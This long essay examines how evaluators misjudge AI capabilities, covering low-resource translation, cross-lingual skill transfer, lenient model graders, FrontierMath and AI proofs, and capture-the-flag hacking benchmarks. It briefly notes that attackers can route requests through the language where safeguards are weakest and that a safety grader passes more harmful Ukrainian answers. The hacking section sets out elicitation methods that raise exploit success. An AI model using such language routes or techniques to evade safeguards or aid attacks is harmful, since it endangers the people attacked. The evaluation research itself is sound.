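Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is unreadable to everyone else. Someone who judges difficulty by what people can do would expect a model to be hopeless at translating it. The same habit can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's skills. A person who can do long division in English can do it in any other language they speak well, so an evaluator who tests a model's arithmetic in English may assume that the result holds in every language the model can write.

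Kalamang is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text available for training models. So are most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, but linguists have described many of them in detail. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that 1,904 languages have a grammar of at least 300 pages.

### Translating from one grammar book

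In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation benchmark using Kalamang. They gave a model a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked it to translate 50 short sentences into Kalamang and 50 from it. The web contains almost no Kalamang, so the model would have to rely on these materials. For a human comparison, Tanzer, who did not know the language, read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the same sentences over several weeks.

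The researchers scored translations with a measure called chrF, which counts the strings of one to six characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. P is the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the translation. The score weights R more heavily:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

For example, if P is 0.5 and R is 0.6, the score is about 58. A perfect match scores 100, but even a useless translation scores well above zero because unrelated words share letters.

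| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Tanzer |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in the whole book at once, which the models of 2023 could not. In February 2024, Google reported that the model learned to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content", according to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. Shaw and colleagues put Gemini's score at 59.1, slightly above Tanzer's, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, describe the model as still falling short of the human.

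Fifty sentences are too few to show whether Gemini or Tanzer translates better. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the uncertainty on its score was about 3 points, more than the gap between Gemini and Tanzer. Google also collected human ratings, but the rater was Tanzer, who was not fluent in the language and whose own translations were in the comparison. One skeptic quoted by Slator asked whether any of the 200 people who could judge the translations had done so.

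The benefit of the materials is much clearer. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without them and 58.2 with them. An evaluator who asked the model to translate Kalamang without the book would have concluded that it couldn't, although with the book it could do about as well as a dedicated beginner.

### What the models learned from the book

A person who translates Kalamang after reading a grammar book has presumably learned some grammar. People may naturally assume the same of a model, and perhaps infer that it could learn other skills from a textbook.

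*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Google's model, either the book's translated examples or its explanations. The paper's scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because its measure, chrF++, also counts matching words and word pairs.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
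|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Translations into English were as good with the book's examples alone as with the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the examples produced about 85% of the whole book's gain, although they make up less than a fifth of its text. Presenting the same examples more clearly, with a word-by-word breakdown of each sentence, reduced the remaining gap to 0.7 points.

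The explanations alone still beat an empty prompt by more than 11 points. Aycock and colleagues suggest they may have helped mainly by mentioning Kalamang words, rather than by teaching the model grammar, because scores across all their prompts rose in line with the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt. A small translation program, trained for an hour on the example sentences, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it did worse into English.

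The benchmark showed that a model could translate an obscure language, but it was poor evidence that the model could learn from a textbook.

The result did not carry over to Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in central Africa but little digital text. Shaw and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Kanuri grammar and dictionary and asked it to translate sentences built around dictionary words. It scored 17.7 on chrF, compared with 13.6 without any materials. It scored 19.2 with a dictionary and translated examples, and a linguist who worked from the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3. One sentence was supposed to advise staying away from a person who is shouting in public, but a Kanuri speaker translated the model's version back into English as advice about someone who "constantly investigates where meetings are being held".

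Anyone who ranked the two languages by number of speakers would have expected Kanuri to be much easier. Part of the difference in scores is because the Kalamang sentences were short and simple. GPT-4.1 did better on simple sentences from a Kanuri handbook, scoring between 27 and 33, but this is still far below its Kalamang score.

### Whether a model has seen a language before

A test of whether a model can learn a language from a book works only if the model did not already know the language. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies train models on trillions of words of text and seldom publish that text. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, add that even a language missing from the web probably shares features with better-documented languages, because the languages are related or their speakers have been in contact.

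Constructed languages, which are deliberately invented, show how much such similarities can matter. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 of them. Some, such as Interlingua, take their vocabulary from natural languages, and most English speakers could guess what "nasce libere e equal" means. Others, such as Klingon, have invented vocabularies. When translating into English, models with publicly available weights averaged 35.2 on the first kind and 14.5 on the second.

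To estimate how often a model had seen each language, the researchers searched the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose training text is publicly searchable. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, translation was better for those that appeared more often (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation). Exposure made little difference for languages with invented vocabularies. Rarity alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a language is for a model, because a rare language can be easy if it resembles common ones.

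GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when writing Toki Pona but only 34.5 when translating it into English, even though its vocabulary of about 130 words might make it look like the easiest language to understand. Jeong and colleagues attribute the low translation score to ambiguity, since a sentence built from so few words can mean many things. The measure probably lowers the score further, because it compares each answer with one reference even when other readings are reasonable.

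### Languages no model has seen

Marmonier and colleagues made new languages by disguising French and Latin with ciphers, which had to be fairly elaborate because models can decipher simple ones. They gave GPT-4o mini the dictionary entries it needed, plus either the translated examples from a grammar book or the full excerpts with explanations. One excerpt gave the rule that nouns ending in the disguised form of "-al" usually take the disguised form of "-aux" in the plural, and listed the exceptions.

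When the model reasoned before translating into the new language, it got 1.8% of answers exactly right with examples and 9.5% with explanations. On plural nouns alone, the figures were 15% and 66%. Accuracy with explanations fell quickly as the grammar became more complex, to 3% when the model also had to handle feminine adjectives and to zero on the hardest French constructions. Further training raised the average to 62.9%, but the model still got almost nothing right in the languages based on Latin, which the training had left out.

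These results conflict with the Kalamang findings less than they seem to. Marmonier and colleagues chose many words that the examples did not cover, so a model often needed the rule, and they gave almost no credit for nearly correct answers. On the Kalamang test, a model could earn much of its score by finding the right words.

Petty and colleagues removed the examples altogether. They wrote formal grammars in which every rule has a version for each of two languages. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, so that "open the box" becomes "the box open". Every sentence has a known correct translation, so the researchers could check for exact matches.

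GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules needed to model a human language. Changing the word order made no significant difference, but GPT-5 did worse in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, and worse still in Hebrew. In Hebrew with vowel marks, it got 0% at every grammar size and sentence length.

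The grammar was the same in each script, and a person with the word list would only have had to copy some extra marks. Petty and colleagues suggest that models drift towards character sequences that were common in training, a tendency that also made rare ciphers hard. An evaluator who saw only the 0% result might conclude that GPT-5 could not apply a grammar, but the results in Latin letters show that it could.

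Stronger models can now work out unfamiliar grammar from a handful of examples. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students get a few words or sentences in a language they have probably never seen and must infer its rules. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave models the 2026 problems before publication. The languages included Komnzo, Iquito and Central Alaskan Yup'ik. Members of the official jury graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal.

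Earlier studies had consistently found models weak at such puzzles. Sánchez and colleagues also found that any prior knowledge of the languages did not significantly help. But the result depended heavily on the model. Two small systems, limited to one modest graphics chip and 30 minutes, scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

### Carrying a skill from English to another language

Mathematics is a convenient test of whether a skill carries over between languages, because the right answer does not depend on the language. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, wrote 100 templates for school word problems in each of 15 languages, then varied the names and numbers to make 30,000 problems. They predicted each model's success from its size, whether it reasoned before answering, how much web text exists in the language, and how far the language's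 grammar differs from English grammar. By this estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

The researchers then left out one language at a time and predicted each model's score in it. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a simple average. Adding results from ten templates in the left-out language reduced the error to about 4 points.

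This is encouraging for evaluators who cannot test every language, but some predictions missed by much more than the average. The formula predicted that Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted. The language features explained 92% of the differences between languages in general, but only 23% of the differences in how particular models performed in particular languages. The study also covers only school mathematics and models with public weights, and none of its languages is nearly as obscure as Kalamang.

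Models lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. They had to put the final answer in a special box, and an answer that the grading program could not read counted as wrong. They followed the instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. To measure arithmetic alone, an evaluator would have to read the unboxed answers too.

Reading comprehension also suffers. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, asked five models the same questions about the same articles, changing only the language of the articles and always having the models answer in English. Across 16 languages, the models' scores were about 17% lower than with the English articles, and languages with fewer digital resources generally had larger gaps.

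Most of that drop also appeared with Portuguese, which has plenty of text. Scores fell from 0.456 in English to 0.395 in Portuguese, and the average gap for the other languages was only 0.016 larger. Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. The scoring may explain part of this, because it rewarded words shared with an English reference answer, and a model reading an English article can copy its wording. Consistent with this, the gaps were largest on questions that asked for facts stated in the text, although most people would expect a reader to struggle more with questions that required deeper interpretation. But human judges also preferred the answers based on higher-resource languages in 61.6% of the comparisons where they had a preference, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

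### Graders that are too generous

Few evaluators can read answers in 20 languages, so many use another model to grade them. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight such graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The graders gave higher marks in languages with less web text, although professionals had translated the material and the scores should have been about the same in each language. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference between languages was about half a point, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom.

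This bias can hide a real decline. If a model's answers get worse in a low-resource language while the grader becomes more lenient, the scores may stay level.

Evaluators usually check a grader by measuring how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. This check misses the bias, because a grader that adds half a point to every Hindi answer still ranks them correctly. The bias appears when an evaluator sets one pass mark for all languages. One grader ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with the same pass mark it accepted 23% of safety-related answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A safety filter like this would let more harmful answers through in Ukrainian.

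Zhou and colleagues found that graders tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but uncertainty did not explain the whole bias. Evaluators can check for this bias by having a grader score translations of answers of known quality.

### What English-only tests can support

For a routine skill in a language with a fair amount of web text, an English score is a reasonable first estimate, and a few test items in that language improve it considerably. An English score is much less useful for predicting whether a particular model will have trouble in a particular language. It is also not a reliable upper limit, since the Apertus models did better on average in other languages than in English.

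Scores expressed as a percentage of English performance can make a large increase in errors look small. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results for its 2025 models this way and encourages customers to test the languages they need. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and reaches 95% of that level in another language. It then answers 85.5% correctly, so its error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, an increase of almost half.

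Evaluators measuring a model's dangerous capabilities need to look for the language in which it performs best. Someone who wants help with an attack can translate the request into that language, so a poor result in Marathi provides little reassurance if the model succeeds in English. When evaluators test what the model will refuse, they need to look for the language in which its safeguards are weakest, because an attacker can choose that language too, and good behavior in English does not show that the safeguards hold in other languages.

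## Mathematics problems and research judgement

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on the standard mathematics benchmarks, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI asked professional mathematicians to write much harder problems for a new benchmark, FrontierMath. It shows how well experts can judge what is difficult for AI when they try to find the hardest tasks.

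### How mathematicians built FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, some of whom have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, and its answer had to be a whole number or some other object that a program could check. The mathematicians made the answers large or complicated enough that a guess had less than a 1% chance of being correct. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

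Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty rating. A typical problem was supposed to take a specialist hours or days. This time was an expert's estimate of human difficulty, since nobody had yet measured how often a large group of people failed the problems.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that Epoch later ran at MIT. Eight teams of outstanding undergraduates and subject experts had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined. The time limit allowed each team only about one person-hour per problem, so the result probably understates what people can do.

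The reviewers also missed many errors. A second review of a random sample in 2024 found mistakes in about 1 problem in 20, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems. Where the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong, so the problem looks harder than it is.

### What the experts expected

The Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers looked at some of the problems before the launch. Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that solving them in the near term would take either a specialist or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. Gowers said they "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". The first scores were consistent with these views, as none of the six leading models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved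 more than 2% of the problems, even with plenty of time to think and the ability to run code.

Epoch then added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs had written as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes an AI system for mathematical research, quotes Epoch's view that some of these problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The system had solved 48% of the Tier 4 problems by May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% the previous autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

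| | FrontierMath | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | not yet released |
| Autumn to end of 2025 | about 40% | 13% |
| May 2026 | no figure here | 48% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 98% |

The experts had ranked the problems fairly well. In late 2025, models did much worse on Tier 4 than on the rest, as its writers intended. But the gap closed within a year, and nothing in the ranking indicated that it would.

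### Forecasts of the scores

The writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. Models passed his 2026 figure a year early and reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Todd blames the mistake on being unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and on misreading low scores. He now thinks that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark like this is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He does not blame the mistake on how hard the problems looked.

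The item response formula similarly suggests that the last part of the rise needed no great acceleration. With a = 1, the odds of success are exp(ability − difficulty), so a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor each month. This adds far fewer percentage points to a score of 2% than to a score of 40%. From November 2024 to the end of 2025, the odds rose about 33-fold. At the same monthly rate, the score would have reached roughly 85% by September 2026, not far from the actual 94%. This calculation was made in hindsight and treats all the problems as equally hard.

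The median forecast in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was more accurate, at 40% for the end of 2025 against an outcome of 40.7%. These forecasters could start from models' earlier scores, which were 2% at first and 24% after OpenAI's o3 appeared. Todd had later scores to work from and still guessed too low, though he was forecasting further ahead.

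Forecasters had no scores to start from when they made predictions about unsolved problems, and these forecasts were much worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do this by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original ideas.

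Mathematicians were surprised too. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Daniel Litt of Toronto bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) writes that she did not believe models could solve major problems until she saw it herself at the end of July. Soon afterwards, models were solving some problems she had failed to solve, each from a single prompt.

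### Three famous problems

One of the summer's results shows why a model can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colors, a large enough set must contain a triangle with all three sides the same color. The question was how quickly the number of points needed grows as k increases.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes a puzzle he once worked on, which asks how few triangle-free networks can cover all the lines between n points. An easy method is to number the points in binary and use one network per digit, joining the points that differ in that digit. This takes about log₂ n networks. Numbering the points in base 5 takes two networks per digit, or about 2 log₅ n. For 625 points, the first method needs 10 networks and the second needs 8, but both totals grow in proportion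 to log n. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the number of networks needed grows more slowly than log n.

Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime, though his own attempts long ago turned out to be in the right direction. He notes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then see that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it quite easily with one small hint. Models can draw on an enormous amount of standard mathematics and keep trying after many failures. The problem may have stayed unsolved because no person had combined the right pieces, not because it needed an idea beyond anyone's reach.

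The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, has a partly similar history. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced that they can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a similar result, found with Levent Alpöge, for the related Euler equations, and the two sides dispute the credit. Guillen (2026) points out in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. So people had already found much of at least one route to results of this kind.

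On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of machine-checkable proof in Lean.

Three examples could be unusual. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved.

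| Rank | Solved per year, 1975–2025 | Solved per year, since May 2026 | Number solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 95% | 5 |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 38% | 4 |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 62% | 23 |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 60% | 63 |

The yearly rates since May are projections from about six months of results. They show no clear tendency for models to do worse on the most famous problems, although companies may have tried harder on those.

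### Research tasks that the same models do badly

Someone who learned only that models could prove the Riemann hypothesis might expect them to handle the ordinary work of a research office. Epoch tested this on its own work, including planning projects, analyzing data and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

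GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on Tier 4, made a basic mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It did not notice that it had under-elicited them.

Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard on any task. The models failed every task partly because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

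Choosing what to research is harder to grade, because there is no agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' choices with the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

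With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and luck could explain almost every model's difference from 50%, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance. The gap between the best model and the researchers is less likely to be luck, but it depends on how the pairs were chosen. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so a model that disagrees with an expert on an ordinary pair of proposals is not obviously wrong.

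Fable 5 also scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. If so, part of the low score comes from a bias that can be corrected.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four fields went on to pursue, instead of using pairwise choices. Models were better at finding the directions that people work on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin rated them furthest below human papers on expected success and closest to them on presentation. Hong and colleagues saw the same split at Epoch, where models suggested promising directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. Many people would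 probably have expected having the idea to be the hard part.

### Testing the explanations

Judging a research proposal is as much abstract reasoning as proving a theorem, so Moravec's account of why reasoning is easy for machines cannot explain the difference in AI performance between the two tasks.

Automatic checking is a more plausible explanation. It helps companies train a model and lets the model discard bad attempts while it works. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones. But mathematics benchmarks contain only the checkable part of mathematics. Epoch AI's collection of open problems, for example, includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, according to its *About FrontierMath*. TASTE differs from such a benchmark in both subject and checkability, so comparing the two cannot show which difference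 matters.

An uncheckable skill within mathematics is more informative. Gowers thinks that models lack a "nose" for whether an approach is making progress. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* recounts how he would get responses from GPT-5.6 Pro claiming to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples to learn from about when to give up. This fits the checking explanation well, but it rests on one mathematician's experience with a model that has since been replaced.

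Large amounts of search could also explain much of the models' success. Gowers suggested in August that models do best when they can try many ideas until one works, and he wondered whether this was why so many of their famous results were counterexamples. Binder counts more cases and finds that the pattern has disappeared. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of recent human ones.

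The amount of search was often modest, too. Binder roughly estimates that nine solved problems took an average of $110 of computing each, compared with $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes. These figures cover only successes. When OpenAI announced its ten solutions at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Still, if 99 attempts in every 100 failed at $110 each, a solution would cost only $11,000. Search also helps little without a way to recognize success, so this explanation partly depends on the first.

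The remaining suspicion is that companies trained their models for the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the controversy that followed, in which OpenAI and Epoch both pointed to a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. The Tier 4 scores allow a check that does not depend on this agreement. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, and Epoch withheld the other 20. A model that had memorized the 28 and solved no others would score 58%. A model that scored 98% must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too, provided that Epoch kept a similar split when it revised the benchmark.

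Memorized answers cannot explain results on the open problems either, provided the problems really were open. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these solutions turned out to be in the literature already. The literature contains no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Companies may well have trained their models heavily on mathematics, but that training would produce real ability, so it is no reason to discount the scores.

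### Solving problems and understanding them

Many mathematicians object that solved problems are the wrong thing to count. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, agrees with the mathematician William Thurston that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers, if and when they understood them. András Juhász replies in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should protect the human ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

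Much of this argument is about what mathematics is for, but it also affects capability assessment. FrontierMath's creators said in 2024 that they had designed each problem to test "genuine mathematical understanding" and had reviewers check that shortcuts would not solve it. This was a natural belief, since a person who solved such problems would almost certainly understand the mathematics. Models now solve nearly all of them, either because they understand the mathematics or because the problems never measured understanding in a machine. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can explain a field or choose its next question has to test that directly.

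The objection is weaker when someone needs only the answer. An attacker with a working method for breaking into a computer does not need to understand why it works.

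## Tests of hacking ability

In 2024, published tests of AI models' hacking ability were mostly reassuring. Several research teams gave language models hacking exercises, saw low scores and concluded that models were still bad at hacking. Other teams then repeated some of these exercises, sometimes with the same models, and got far higher scores by changing how the models worked on them.

Most of the exercises are "capture the flag" puzzles, which security professionals use for training and contests. Each puzzle hides a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website, and a player solves it by submitting the flag. A computer can check the answer, which usually shows whether an attempt failed but not why.

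### Meta's test and Google's retest

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. Bhatt and colleagues gave models small programs with security flaws and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. They generated most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorized the answers, and they aimed for tests that were "challenging but not impossible" for the best models. No model did well, and most scored zero on two of the main kinds of test. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defense.

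Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test made the task unrealistically difficult. A model received a whole program and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning or trying the string first. A human expert would probably do badly under those rules too. Glazunov and Brand gave models the same problems through Project Naptime, their own agent set-up (the tools, instructions and software loop that let a model work in several steps). Models could look through the code, run scripts, watch the program run and submit answers for checking.

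The tests came in two groups, both about programs that mishandle memory. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to make a program print a score it could not normally reach. In the memory corruption tests, it had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows, where 1.00 is perfect.

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 |
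| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The improvement had different causes in the two groups of tests. In the buffer overflow tests, most of it came from the new set-up, Naptime, which raised the score on a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. In the memory corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand first added software that made crashes easier to reproduce. This alone doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32, apparently because half of the correct answers had previously gone unrecorded. Naptime then improved the score only a little on a single attempt, but a lot over 20 attempts.

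Project Zero's summary gives the second improvement as 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the best score of any model in Meta's paper, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. The 0.76 is also too high, because some programs had an easy way to crash that Meta had not intended. With that easy crash removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55.

Some models also did badly on the buffer overflow tests because the prompt didn't include an instruction to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

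The retest followed five principles, each of which corrects an assumption that a test can easily make about models.

| Principle | Assumption it corrects |
|---|---|
| Give the model room to reason | A model that can find the answer can state it immediately |
| Let it interact with the program | A model's first answer is the best it can do |
| Give it suitable tools | A model can calculate exactly because it is software |
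| Check every answer automatically | A person or another model can tell whether a plausible answer is right |
| Allow several separate attempts | A model will consider all its ideas in one attempt |

Meta's test already checked answers automatically, so the fourth principle applies to other tests. Glazunov and Brand had made the last assumption themselves. They had hoped a model would weigh several ideas within one attempt, but found it much more efficient to start new attempts.

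Under the first three principles, a model gets what any human security researcher would have. Evaluators might therefore have avoided much of this error by thinking more about how people do the task, although doing so misleads them in other cases.

Glazunov and Brand thought the models of 2024 still needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work, and did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right at the time, even though its scores were poor evidence for it.

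### School-level puzzles

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In 2024, a Google DeepMind study reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of them and suggested that the model had little hacking ability. Another study that year introduced EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, which solved 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Palisade, reported a score of 95%.

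These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and scored them on 81, 100 and 85 puzzles respectively. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, most of which depended on unavailable web pages. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, so the gap between EnIGMA and Palisade may be closer to 10 percentage points than 23.

Palisade's own experiments better separate the effect of newer models from that of elicitation, because they all use the same 85 puzzles.

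| Model and set-up | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic set-up, one attempt | 40 |
| o1-preview, basic set-up, one attempt | 49 |
| GPT-4o, basic set-up, one attempt | 26 |
| GPT-4o, basic set-up, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, improved set-up, five attempts | 79 |
| GPT-4o with o1-preview as planner, improved set-up, five attempts | 81 |

In the basic set-up, o1-preview solved nine more puzzles than the older GPT-4, while GPT-4o solved 14 fewer. GPT-4o solved 53 more once Palisade improved the set-up and allowed more attempts. Having the newer o1-preview write the plans added only two, so nearly all of Palisade's improvement on GPT-4o's starting score came from elicitation. Palisade did not rerun Gemini 1.0, so its results don't show how much of the rise from DeepMind's 29% came from elicitation.

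The improvements were fairly ordinary. The basic setup allowed ten actions and cut off the output of each command after 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but had no actions left to submit it. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the puzzles, had noted that neither people nor agents can usually solve one in a single attempt. Palisade let its agent write down its thinking before each action, make a plan, use more software and take up to 30 turns.

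The agent would probably score below 95% on new puzzles of this kind. Palisade improved the agent by studying its failures on the same puzzles it used for the final score. The models may also have seen some answers in training, since when Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Leaving out those nine would hardly change the percentage, but the models might also remember how to solve other puzzles whose flags they don't remember.

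### Open competitions

Palisade concluded that a single team is unlikely to find the best way to use a model. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) connect this to the "evals gap", an Apollo Research term they use for the shortfall between what tests show and what models can do. They propose narrowing this gap by paying many teams to compete at getting the best performance from AI.

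Palisade tried this in March 2025 at two contests run with the training company Hack The Box. The first had 20 puzzles, and 403 teams registered. Palisade set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half, based on how one of its own agents had done on older puzzles. That agent solved 14, and four others solved 19 each. Palisade had underestimated its own agent somewhat, although with only 20 puzzles, luck could explain much of the difference. It had underestimated other people's agents by more.

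The best AI team finished in the top 5% of registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one puzzle. Its developers had spent about 500 hours building their agent, CAI, which solved 19 puzzles. Another participant spent 17 hours and solved the same number. Palisade also solved 19, using Anthropic's standard coding agent, Claude Code, with a suitable prompt.

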